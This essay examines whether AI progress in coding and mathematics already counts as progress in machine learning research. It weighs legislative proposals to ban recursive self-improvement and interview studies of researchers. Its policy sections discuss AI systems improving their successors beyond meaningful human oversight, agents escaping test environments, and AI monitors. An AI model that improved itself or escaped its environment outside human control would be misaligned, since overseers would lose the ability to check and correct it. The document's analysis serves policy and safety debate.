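# Are gains in coding and mathematics already gains in AI research ability?

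## What proposals to restrict AI forbid and what they leave open

In machine learning, a computer works out its own rules from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Almost all of today's prominent AI systems are built this way. Machine learning research is the search for better ways to build or train such systems, from choosing a question to interpreting the result. For most of the field's history people did all of this work, but AI systems now do some of it. Since 2024, some researchers, campaigners and US politicians have proposed to ban or limit the use of AI for this research while still allowing other uses, such as writing software and proving theorems.

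### Language models, code and proofs

The systems at issue are mostly language models. A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each fragment that might come next. Training sets the model's billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer feeds the model human-written text, compares the model's prediction with the fragment that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. To produce an answer, the trained model predicts one fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again.

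Programs and proofs are text, and the training data contain many of both, so a model learns to write them the same way it learns to write letters. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This works best where a machine can easily judge success. For code, developers run the program against tests. For mathematics, they compare the final answer with a known one, or require the proof in a formal language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Coding and mathematics offer an almost endless supply of well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a stated goal and a way to check success. Developers also turn models into agents by connecting them to a computer, so that they can open files, run commands, read the error messages and try again.

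Much of a machine learning researcher's week would look familiar to any programmer. Suppose she suspects that a model would learn arithmetic faster if it saw the easy examples first. She reads what others have tried, works out on paper what effect to expect, and changes the training program to sort the examples. Computing time is expensive, so she tries the idea on a small model. The run crashes, and she spends a day finding out why. She then compares the curves for sorted and unsorted data, and the sorted one looks slightly better. Now she has to decide whether the gap is real or an accident of the random starting weights, whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger, and whether the idea deserves more of the team's chips than a colleague's idea.

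Those last decisions call for research judgement, the ability to choose questions and experiments that are worth the effort and to interpret the results correctly. No test she could run on Friday would settle whether she chose well. A system's research ability is how well it can do machine learning research, alone or as an assistant. That covers all the work in her week, including both dealing with the crash and making those decisions.

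### Assistants and replacements

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. People who fear it expect each generation to arrive faster than the last, until nobody can check what the newest systems are or do. The process is "full" when no human takes part. BOL News reports that OpenAI says no fully autonomous self-improvement is happening today, and that Anthropic says its systems cannot build their own successors independently. Both companies also report that their models already speed up parts of AI development.

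An AI assistant writes the sorting code a researcher asks for, while she still chooses the question and interprets the results. An AI that replaces her does her whole job. Many arrangements fall between these two. For example, a manager who approves a weekly list of experiments that agents have already proposed, run and interpreted is still taking part, at least formally.

Some researchers want AI research to stay at the assisted end. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue for "co-improvement", in which developers build AI specifically to work with human researchers, from first ideas through to experiments. They think this is safer than self-improvement and easier to achieve. They also expect it to accelerate AI research, so a rule that keeps people involved need not slow that research down.

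### The wording of the proposals

The broadest prohibition comes from A Narrow Path, a plan that staff of the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024. A Narrow Path aims to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for at least twenty years. One of its safety conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". The others rule out systems that can break out of their environment and systems without known bounds, and cap general intelligence below the superhuman level. Taken literally, the condition on improvement would forbid even a model that tidies up a researcher's training program, because it does not distinguish AI that assists researchers from AI that replaces them. A critic called the condition too onerous almost immediately, and the staff replied that it applies only to systems "found" by mathematical optimisation and does not affect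 most ordinary software.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas released on 3 September 2026, defines superintelligence as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A program that outdid every living mathematician but could do nothing else would seem to fall outside the definition, since mathematics alone is not a broad range. The summary has no clause on AI research or self-improvement.

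The bill followed three weeks later, and it goes further on this point. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. If the clause is as broad as that description, it is in effect a rule about research ability, and its scope depends heavily on what counts as "help". It could cover a coding assistant that saves a researcher an afternoon, even though nobody using the same assistant to build a shop's website would think of it as a step towards superintelligence.

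Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which the House version generally defines as any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The leading companies' current models almost certainly exceed that figure. The Standard reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model), or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. By that account, a coding assistant already on sale could stay on sale, but its maker could not improve it. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News. The bill would therefore hold back coding and mathematics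 too during the pause, at least in large models, and could leave room for better tools only afterwards.

The text is public. Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 a day later. Both went to committee, and neither has become law. The Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. The wording may change again by then.

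Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that "recursively self-improve" and models that autonomously change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, according to Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The same agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, the most capable ones, and independent auditors would work inside each company that builds them.

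Khanna gave CNBC a summary of the bill in late September, and the press accounts that followed differ on what it would ban. Stan describes a ban on models that do improve themselves, while Common Dreams describes a ban on AI that is "capable of improving itself" without human input. A regulator applying the first wording would look at what a company does with its models. The second wording could make a model illegal because of what it is able to do, even if its owner only used it to write accounting software, and the regulator would need a test for that ability. Khanna's own explanation does not settle which wording is right. He told NBC that he means "AI that can train itself" without human beings, and that nobody can build it yet, as IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports. In the same interview he called for an enforceable treaty with China on the same ban. He also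 supports the Sanders-Casar bill and described it as aimed specifically at recursive self-improvement, but its sponsors' September summary does not support that description.

Khanna does not seem to have introduced his own bill. No report of an introduction had appeared by 4 December 2026, and the full text does not appear to be public. IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026), published that day, reports that he was still calling on Congress to regulate and tax AI, this time at a shadow hearing, an unofficial session without the powers of a committee.

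Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has called for a narrower ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. According to BOL News, he is concerned about systems that independently develop more capable successors and could move beyond meaningful human oversight. Because the ban covers only full autonomy, a company could still hand most of its research to AI as long as people kept real control of the rest. Someone would have to decide how much control counts as real.

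Other recent calls omit the qualifier. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a ban on recursive self-improvement during the 2026 campaign. Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* explains the term as AI models developing more sophisticated versions of themselves and doesn't mention whether people take part. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (Brakel, 2026) asks governments to press companies to limit its use until research has made it safe. Mark Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, credits the demand to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. Because Brakel's wording restricts only use, companies could comply while their models kept the underlying skill.

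### Why leave coding and mathematics alone

None of the clauses quoted above mentions coding or mathematics, so the proposals permit both mostly by omission. The reasons for permitting them come from hopes about what AI will still be useful for.

A ban on good coding tools would mostly hurt people who will never train a model. Hospitals, banks and small firms all depend on programs that are expensive to write and maintain, and they benefit from an assistant that writes those programs well.

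Science is the reason restrictionists give most readily for wanting powerful AI tools. Sanders, in the speech that TechRadar covers, called AI a national emergency but granted its value for research and health care. *A Narrow Path* describes hopes for an end to disease and for nearly limitless energy, and the last phase of its plan is to build transformative AI that stays under human control. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would prohibit superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work), and devotes part of his argument to what people should build instead. All three want powerful tools, and tools for physics or drug design will need to calculate and program.

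Another reason is safety. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposes "Scientist AIs", systems designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and suggests using them as monitors and guardrails for AI agents that do pursue goals. Such a monitor would presumably have to be competent at both coding and reasoning to follow the code and reasoning of the agents it watched.

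Formal verification supports the same conclusion. When programmers test software, they try it on the inputs they have thought of. In formal verification, they write a specification of exactly what the program must do, then prove that it does so on every possible input, with a machine checking each step of the proof. A verified program can still fail if the specification is wrong, but it will meet that specification even on inputs nobody tested. Such proofs take experts so long that very little software has them. An AI system that is strong at both programming and proof could make them much faster to produce, which would close many of the security holes that attackers use, including those that might let an AI agent leave its test environment.

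A Narrow Path also calls for "safe-by-design AI engineering", and it is hard to picture engineers achieving that without this kind of help. But designing a safer AI system is machine learning research, so an AI tool that contributed to it would be an AI improving an AI.

The objection to all these proposals is that by getting better at coding and mathematics, a system already gets better at machine learning research. If that is right, it is unclear whether any rule could permit the first improvement and forbid the second.

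## The objection stated premise by premise

People usually make the objection in a sentence or two, which hides how many separate claims it contains. Here it is in full:

1. Coding and mathematics are parts of machine learning research.
2. Improving these parts improves the whole by a large factor.
3. Nobody can improve them in an AI system without also improving its research ability.
4. So no rule about skills can permit better coding and mathematics and forbid better research ability.

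Premise 1 is fairly old. According to an analysis from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, the tasks open to automation include those that make up AI research and development, so progress in AI would speed up further progress. The speedup would come from many separate AI services rather than from a single machine improving itself. In the objection, likewise, a coding assistant and a theorem prover could together help people build better AI systems even if neither could redesign itself.

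*Radical Optionality* claims that an early version of recursive self-improvement is already occurring. Its evidence is that engineers at some leading companies say current AI systems write a significant majority of the code used to create the next ones. This is good support for premise 1 but weaker support for premise 2, because the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much sooner the next model arrived.

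Premise 3 does not follow from the other two, although it can seem to. Suppose research ability R depends on coding skill C, mathematical skill M and research judgement J, so that R = f(C, M, J), and R rises whenever any of the three rises and the others stay fixed. Raising C alone then raises R. But a developer could try to improve a model's coding without raising R in two ways. It could train the model on websites and databases and leave it no better at the kind of code that researchers write, in which case C, as the formula uses it, would not change. It could also raise C while lowering J, or while removing what the model knows about training methods, so that R stayed level. Premise 3 is the claim that neither plan would work, and only evidence about how models learn can settle that.

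The conclusion is also narrower than it seems, because it concerns only rules about what a system is able to do. A rule against using any model for machine learning research could withstand the objection even if all three premises were true.

### Three meanings of "already are"

The claim that gains in coding "already are" gains in research ability may mean that coding and research are the same activity. A programmer who repairs a crashed training run is doing machine learning research, because such repairs are part of research. A model that gets better at them has, by definition, gotten better at research.

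They may instead mean that coding is an input to research, so faster programming lets a researcher try more ideas. The number of extra ideas she can try depends on how much of her week she spent programming and on whether something else, such as a queue for chips, then holds her up.

Or they may mean that coding skill predicts research ability. Taller schoolchildren read better on average because they are older, so height itself doesn't improve their reading. Coding scores and research ability might similarly rise together because more computing power and better training data tend to improve both.

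People often treat success in mathematics as a sign of wider AI ability. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) asks how anyone can dismiss the possibility that AI will eventually surpass people at all cognitive tasks if it can solve problems that resisted generations of mathematicians. This worry does not depend on anyone using those theorems to train a model.

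Premise 1 needs the "same activity" meaning, at least for some coding and some mathematics. Premise 2 needs the "input" meaning, since it is about how much a better part adds to the whole. Premise 3 needs something stronger than prediction. If coding and research ability have risen together in every model so far, that may only be because no developer had a reason to separate them, and a law would give developers a reason. Anyone who defends premise 3 with a correlation between test scores would therefore have to explain why the correlation would hold once developers tried to separate the two abilities.

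### Six pieces of work

Fixing a memory leak in a web server is not machine learning research, but skill at it probably predicts skill at fixing a similar fault in a training run. A leaking server sets aside some memory for each visitor and never releases it, so after a few days the machine runs out and crashes. A programmer reproduces the fault, watches which objects pile up, and finds the line that should have released them. A training run can fail in the same way, by keeping a record of every step until the memory is full, and a programmer would track that down by much the same method.

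Writing a faster matrix-multiplication routine for a GPU, the type of chip on which developers train most models, is closer to AI. Most of the computation in training a language model is matrix multiplication, and multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each takes about 2n³ additions and multiplications. The chip does arithmetic quickly but fetches numbers from its main memory slowly. A naive routine makes about 2n³ fetches. A better one copies b-by-b blocks of numbers into a small, fast memory and uses each number b times before discarding it, which cuts the fetches to about 2n³/b. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) lists hardware utilisation, along with code, optimisation and data curation, among the parts of AI development that AI can help to automate. But a weather service could use the same routine in its forecasts, so whether writing it counts as machine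 learning research depends on the programmer's purpose, which no test of skill could reveal.

Proving a convergence bound for an optimiser is both pure mathematics and machine learning research. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training, and a convergence bound limits how far the model's error can be from the lowest possible error after a given number of steps. Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. By a standard theorem, after T steps of a suitable size its error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most LD²/(2T), where D is the distance from the starting point to the best setting of the weights and L measures how quickly the slope can change. Doubling the number of steps halves this bound. The theorem assumes that the error surface is convex, roughly the shape of a bowl, which is not true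 of large neural networks. Many such proofs change nothing about how anyone trains a large model. So a gain in mathematics can be a gain in research ability by definition and still be worth very little as an input to AI development.

Debugging a training run's data loader takes ordinary programming. The loader reads examples from disk, shuffles them and passes them to the model in batches. Suppose the run crashes every night, and the loader restarts from the beginning of the same shuffled order each time. The model then sees some examples repeatedly and never reaches others. Finding and fixing this bug is part of the research in a research project, but it is maintenance in a hospital that is training a standard model on its own scans.

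Designing and running a learning-rate experiment takes more than programming. The learning rate sets how far each training step shifts the weights. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, training wastes computing time. A researcher might train a small model at five different rates, with three random starting points for each, and compare the fifteen results. Launching the runs is coding, but it takes research judgement to choose the five rates, decide that three starting points are enough, and predict whether the best rate would also be best for a far larger model. When an AI system does this work alongside a researcher, the collaboration is close to the co-improvement that Weston and Foerster recommend.

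An agent could also repeat that experiment loop overnight. The researcher gives it a budget of computing time at six in the evening, and it picks a rate, trains a model, reads the result and picks another until morning. Beyond the skills the daytime experiment required, it mainly needs to stay on task through a long series of steps. The main difference is that nobody checks its choices for fourteen hours.

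Some researchers would draw the line near here. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that in 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award recipients, proposed a red line against AI systems improving themselves or other AIs unless people explicitly approve the change and help make it. It adds that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. The researcher approved the budget, but it is unclear from the scientists' wording whether that is enough.

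*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* considers a similar rule, against AI that can modify its own behaviour without a training process that has a human in the loop, and lists several obvious problems with it. One is that a language model's memory can change its behaviour even if its weights never change. The overnight agent works this way, since its notes on the first thirty runs affect what it tries next.

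### Compilers and electricity

The most damaging reply to the objection is that it proves too much. A reader made the same kind of reply to *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, pointing out that most advanced process manufacturing already uses some form of closed-loop AI control, so a general restriction would affect ordinary factories.

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a chip can run. Almost every machine learning experiment depends on one, and better compilers make experiments run faster. If we replace "coding and mathematics" with "compilers", the four steps lead to the conclusion that no rule could permit better compilers and forbid AI systems that do research. The same substitution works for electricity. Nobody thinks a ban on automated AI research would have to cover power stations, so at least one of the steps must fail.

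Defenders of the objection can answer that premise 2 requires a large factor. A compiler that makes every program 5% faster lets a laboratory run only about 5% more experiments on the same chips. Researchers need electricity but already have it, so a slightly steadier supply would change little. A model that wrote and debugged most of a laboratory's code could make a much bigger difference.

They can add that AI feeds back into itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, distinguishes cascades from cycles. In a cascade, one development leads to another, as electricity led to computers and computers to machine learning. In a cycle, the later development also benefits the earlier one, and the process can repeat.

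Compilers have feedback too, though, so feedback alone does not make AI special. Programmers can write a compiler in the language it translates, so an improved compiler can translate its own code and then run faster. Translating it again gives no further gain. Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer, has argued that AI, too, can improve itself only up to a point.

Whether a cycle of improvement speeds up or dies out depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include loops that explode, loops that only multiply the speed of progress, and loops whose gains quickly run out. Ord compares these possibilities using a standard model from economics, in which the level of capability, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = kAᵖ, where k is a positive constant.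 If p is negative, growth slows over time, and if p is 0, A rises in a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than a straight line but slower than exponential. If p is 1, growth is exponential, so each doubling takes as long as the one before.

When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A approaches infinity at a finite time. With p = 2 and a starting level A₀, A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), which has no finite value when t reaches 1/(kA₀). *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* includes this kind of blow-up in its definition of a singularity. No physical process reaches infinity, so a shortage of chips, power or something else would have to slow the growth first.

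Compilers have a low p because their returns shrink almost to nothing after one round. We can't infer p for AI systems that write code and prove theorems just from the fact that researchers use both.

Recursive self-improvement would be a reason to treat AI differently even without an explosion. Ord expects it to speed up work that creates risk more than work that reduces it, so capabilities would advance faster than safety research and the companies' own deliberations. That could happen even if self-improvement only doubled the speed of progress and then levelled off.

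The appeal to size therefore lets the objection avoid the absurd conclusion about power stations, but it also weakens the objection. If only large gains count, a rule could permit small ones, and "no rule" becomes "no rule without a threshold". Defenders might respond that small gains compound. Ten successive improvements of 10% each multiply output by about 2.6, and a regulator who judged each release separately would have approved all ten.

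Reading is a more awkward comparison than electricity, because it is a skill and research depends on it heavily. A model that understands English more accurately will understand research papers more accurately. The same four steps imply that no rule could permit better reading and forbid better research ability. Someone who holds the objection can accept this and say that almost any broad improvement to a general-purpose model makes it a better researcher. That position is consistent, but it gives coding and mathematics no special role, and it leaves open whether the argument applies to a narrow system, such as a prover that handles only formal theorems.

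### Blurred boundaries

Another version of the objection relies on borderline cases. Many jobs fall between the web server and the overnight agent, each only slightly different from the next, with no obvious place to draw a line. This proves very little, because the jobs at the two ends can still be very different, and a line between them can be useful even if it separates some jobs that are nearly alike. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour separates drivers at 69 from drivers at 71, who are about equally dangerous, but it is useful because it also separates drivers at 50 from drivers at 110.

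Legislators in this field already work with blurred terms, and the EU has a functioning law despite them. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies only to systems that meet its definition of an "AI system". Six months later, the European Commission had to explain that definition in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), regulators have many fairly well-developed definitions of an AI system but few of an AI model, and often define a model only by its relation to a system. This causes practical difficulty because the Act gives different duties to the providers of each.

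Vagueness does have drawbacks. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), which discusses legal thresholds for AI models, argues that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. A test of whether a system "can do machine learning research" would probably have several parts. LawAI, a legal research institute, advised a California working group to consider how well each element of a definition tracks risk and how hard it is to circumvent.

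A cap on coding test scores would be clear, but it is hard to see how it would help. It would track the risk only if research ability rises with coding skill, and in that case it would forbid the tools that the rule ought to permit.

In the United States, the drafting matters more than it used to. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) explains that Congress used to rely on agencies to interpret and update unclear terms. In its 2024 Loper Bright decision, the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to those interpretations. Congress can still expressly delegate a definition to an agency, so Aspen Digital slightly overstates the change when it concludes that Congress can no longer hand this job to agencies. But a bill that banned "AI research by AI" and said no more would leave judges to decide what those words mean.

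Good drafting cannot answer premise 3, however. The premise is that a model that learns to repair a web server also gets better at running a learning-rate experiment, and even a perfectly sharp boundary between the two jobs would not separate the abilities behind them.

### A Narrow Path and "found systems"

A Narrow Path, ControlAI's 2024 plan, faced both difficulties within days. The policy that would enforce its condition "No AIs improving AIs" is less strict than that wording suggests. It would stop AIs from playing "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs", but they could still write "trivial functions" or correct a programmer's typos. Using a language model to train itself by optimising its own parameters would be illegal.

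In October 2024 a critic argued that the boundary between major and minor contributions would be either far too restrictive to implement or far too weak to be useful. The critic gave the example of a function that automatically searches for good training settings, which the critic would personally call trivial. Programmers also often let an assistant draft a function they could have written more slowly themselves, and then edit it. At some point the time saved presumably makes the assistant's contribution major, but the critic saw no way to say where. Companies would have extraordinary incentives to push against any limit, because the limit would hinder their basic work.

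The critic held this view only "semi-weakly", and the fuzzy boundary is not enough to establish it, because two things can differ even when some cases fall between them. The example is still a good one, because a function that searches over settings is most of what an overnight learning-rate search needs. A company could have an AI write the "trivial" function and then let it run until morning.

ControlAI's staff replied that the critic had overlooked a definition. The policy applies to "found systems", meaning AI systems that developers find by mathematical optimisation, and excludes AI or other code that people write. Nobody writes a language model's weights, so the policy covers such models. People do write compilers, and a power station is not software, so the definition excludes these absurd cases. The staff concluded that the measure covers only a very small subset of AI activity.

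The next question was whether the definition would cover nearly all useful AI systems today, including ChatGPT, because gradient descent finds their weights. Under the staff's wording, it would. The exemption applies to a lot of software, but to hardly any of the software people disagree about.

The six pieces of work show how little the definition sorts. If a language model does each of them, the ban gives roughly these results:

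| Work by a language model | Does it improve an AI system? | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a web server's memory leak | No | Permitted |
| Writing a faster matrix-multiplication routine | Indirectly, if someone trains models with it | Unclear |
| Proving a convergence bound | Only if someone changes an optimiser because of it | Probably permitted |
| Debugging a data loader | Yes, usually a little | Permitted if the repair is "trivial" |
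| Designing and running a learning-rate experiment | Yes | Forbidden if the model's role is "major" |
| Repeating the experiment overnight | Yes | Forbidden |

The language model is a found system in every row, so "found" doesn't affect any of the results. They depend on "improve", "major" and "trivial", the words the critic complained about.

The definition matters only when something other than a language model does the work. A hand-written search program could try learning rates all night without breaking the rule, even if it found the same winning rate as an agent. But developers have long used small trained classifiers to pick out good web pages for training data. Such a classifier is a found system that helps to improve an AI, so a strict reading would forbid using it, though hardly anyone regards the practice as dangerous. Code written by a language model seems to fit neither of the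 two categories that the staff described, because no person wrote it and no optimiser searched for it directly. This gap is awkward because AI now writes so much of the code at the leading companies.

ControlAI's other documents word the idea differently. Its policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would bar AI systems from building or upgrading others, "particularly those not directly written by humans". "Particularly" suggests that the ban also covers hand-written systems, which the staff's reply had excluded. Elsewhere the brief refers only to "autonomous self-improvement", and ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* refers to "automated AI research". Under either phrase, an assistant that repairs data loaders would be much more likely to be allowed. An entrant in a June 2025 hackathon on *A Narrow Path* also objected to vague wording. According to Longterm Wiki's *Red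 Teaming A Narrow Path*, the entrant began by correcting the plan's definitions and judged its policies on AI capabilities technically unsound, though a hackathon entry is weak evidence.

The idea has since reached the British parliament. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* reported on 7 September 2026 that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due to introduce ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill the next day, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* confirms that he did. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law. It would ban superintelligence and monitor and restrict its "precursors". ControlAI's short summary, *UK ASI Draft Bill*, does not define that word. *The Direct Institutional Plan* counts automated AI research and hacking as precursors and does not mention coding or mathematics.

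## How much of machine learning research is coding and mathematics

These proposals leave coding and mathematics alone. Whether that matters depends on how much of machine learning research the two make up. Researchers use them at different stages of a project and in very different amounts.

### One project from question to result

Suppose a researcher's team keeps running out of memory when training models. The training program stores each weight as a 32-bit number, and she wonders whether 16 bits would be enough. She got the idea from reading other people's work and knowing her team's memory problem, so it took almost no coding or mathematics.

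Next she works out the theory, which takes about a page of mathematics. A common 16-bit format can store 1 and roughly 1.0078 but nothing in between. If a training step adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store, which is 1. After a thousand such steps the weight should be 2, but it is still 1.

Random rounding solves the problem. Suppose the exact result lies a fraction p of the way from a storable number a to the next storable number up, a + s. The computer rounds up with probability p and down with probability 1 − p, so the average result is (1 − p)a + p(a + s) = a + ps, which is the exact result. In her example, the weight now moves on about one step in eight, and after a thousand steps it reaches 2 on average.

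To test this, she designs an experiment using a model that trains in a day. It compares 32-bit weights, 16-bit weights with ordinary rounding, and 16-bit weights with random rounding. She can work out how many repeats she needs with elementary statistics, but deciding whether such a small model would reveal the problems of a big one takes research judgement.

Implementation is nearly all coding. The researcher rewrites the code that updates the weights and adds a routine that generates random numbers on the chip fast enough not to slow training. She launches the runs, monitors them and restarts any that fail.

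Her program trains on eight chips at once, each with its own copy of the model. The copies should stay identical, but they drift apart. After two days she discovers that each chip rounds its copy differently because it draws its own random numbers, which takes one line of code to fix.

At the end, the 16-bit model with random rounding makes slightly more errors than the 32-bit model. She can use statistics to test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, but she has to judge whether saving memory is worth the extra errors.

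The researcher spends most of this project coding and debugging, and one afternoon on mathematics. Without the mathematics, she would have written a working program that trained a useless model, so the share of time a stage takes is a poor guide to how much the result depends on it.

### How researchers spend their time

The best evidence on real projects comes from *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers, whose descriptions of their work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Creating hypotheses and planning were vital but seemed to take relatively little of a project's time. Engineering, such as coding and debugging, took more.

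All eight researchers expected engineering to be the main source of automation in AI research over the following five years. Most also thought their work would speed up significantly if they had an AI system that could solve the existing tests of AI research, which focus on engineering. Epoch AI notes that they distinguished building a prototype from making an established system run faster, so "engineering" covers more than one kind of work.

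These findings describe time use in words rather than percentages. They come from interviews with eight people, and people often misjudge how they spend their time.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, comes closest to giving a number. It refers in passing to "the single-digit fraction of work that is direction-setting", which would leave more than 90% for everything else. The article gives no supporting measurement and does not explain whether "work" means hours, tasks or effort. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a coding assistant. The figure is consistent with what Epoch AI's researchers described, but it is too imprecise to use in a calculation.

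A better list of tasks might eventually produce better figures. Economists study automation using O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs. Its entry for computer researchers is broad, and one of the tasks is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. One category, "Run", includes watching training runs and keeping large groups of chips working. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

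Epoch AI suggests tracking the fraction of tasks that AI has automated, but a simple count would give a ten-minute check the same weight as a month of debugging. To measure what share of the job a new coding tool affects, researchers would need to log the hours they spend on each task. The list of tasks could also become outdated. For example, Epoch AI notes that AI systems might not need memos summarising a project's results if they had other ways to communicate.

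The share of time researchers spend on each task also changes, even when the project requires the same work. If an assistant takes over most of a researcher's programming, she spends more of her week choosing experiments and checking results, but the project needs as much code as before. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, which reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much code. A survey of researchers' hours today might find that coding is a small part of research simply because people have handed it over to AI.

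### Interviews with 25 researchers

The largest interview study on this question supports both the objection and one of the main replies to it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies (defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

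Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, in which AI first helps people to program, then handles parts of the research by itself, and eventually runs whole projects. One research scientist at a frontier company came very close to stating the objection, saying that a model "really good at coding is almost already very good at ML R&D", though it might need "a little bit of actual work".

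Fifteen participants also distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the main difficulty was validation, since a model can produce plenty of ideas but must still separate the good ones from the bad. Because 17 of the 25 participants described the path from coding to research, at least seven must have expressed both views. The views are compatible if a strong coding model does most of the research work but still needs someone to choose that work.

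Participants treated programming as both part of the job and a sign of progress. They mentioned coding ability eight times among the milestones that would change their minds. A professor suggested watching for a model that could write 10,000 correct lines of code, because it could then rewrite most of PyTorch, which many researchers use to build their models. Participants also mentioned success in mathematics competitions, but as a demonstration of ability, and nobody is quoted as expecting theorems to speed up training. Eleven participants mentioned a shortage of computing power as a possible limit, which better code can ease but not remove.

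Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One difficulty was that a precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, can become a poor measure of the danger it is supposed to represent. Almost all favoured transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research.

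The sample limits how much we can rely on these numbers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. Seven participants came from a search for papers on topics like recursive self-improvement, eight from related conference workshops, and ten from recommendations and professional contacts. People who agree to spend an hour on this subject may well take it more seriously than their colleagues do. One author developed the themes alone, and Claude classified participants' positions for the charts, so no second person checked the coding of the transcripts. Field and colleagues deliberately included sceptics and do not claim that their participants represent the field.

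They also found that researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have watched the tools improve from the inside, but they also work for firms that need to impress investors. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress*, an earlier study, reports interviews with five researchers. Together, the three studies cover at most 38 people.

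### Coding jobs inside a laboratory

The scientist's remark about coding is easiest to believe of the jobs that keep experiments running, such as fixing training code. A bug that crashes a run is easy to notice, but a subtler one might put the answer the model is supposed to predict into its input. The model would then do very well in training and badly afterwards. A researcher who misses the bug may wrongly discard an idea or publish one that doesn't work.

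Anthropic describes a crash on a much larger scale, in which a routine upgrade began to bring down tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the machines, and Claude tried one setting at a time on the running jobs until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days. Anthropic selected this single incident, but the work was plainly part of machine learning research, and it required ordinary debugging skill.

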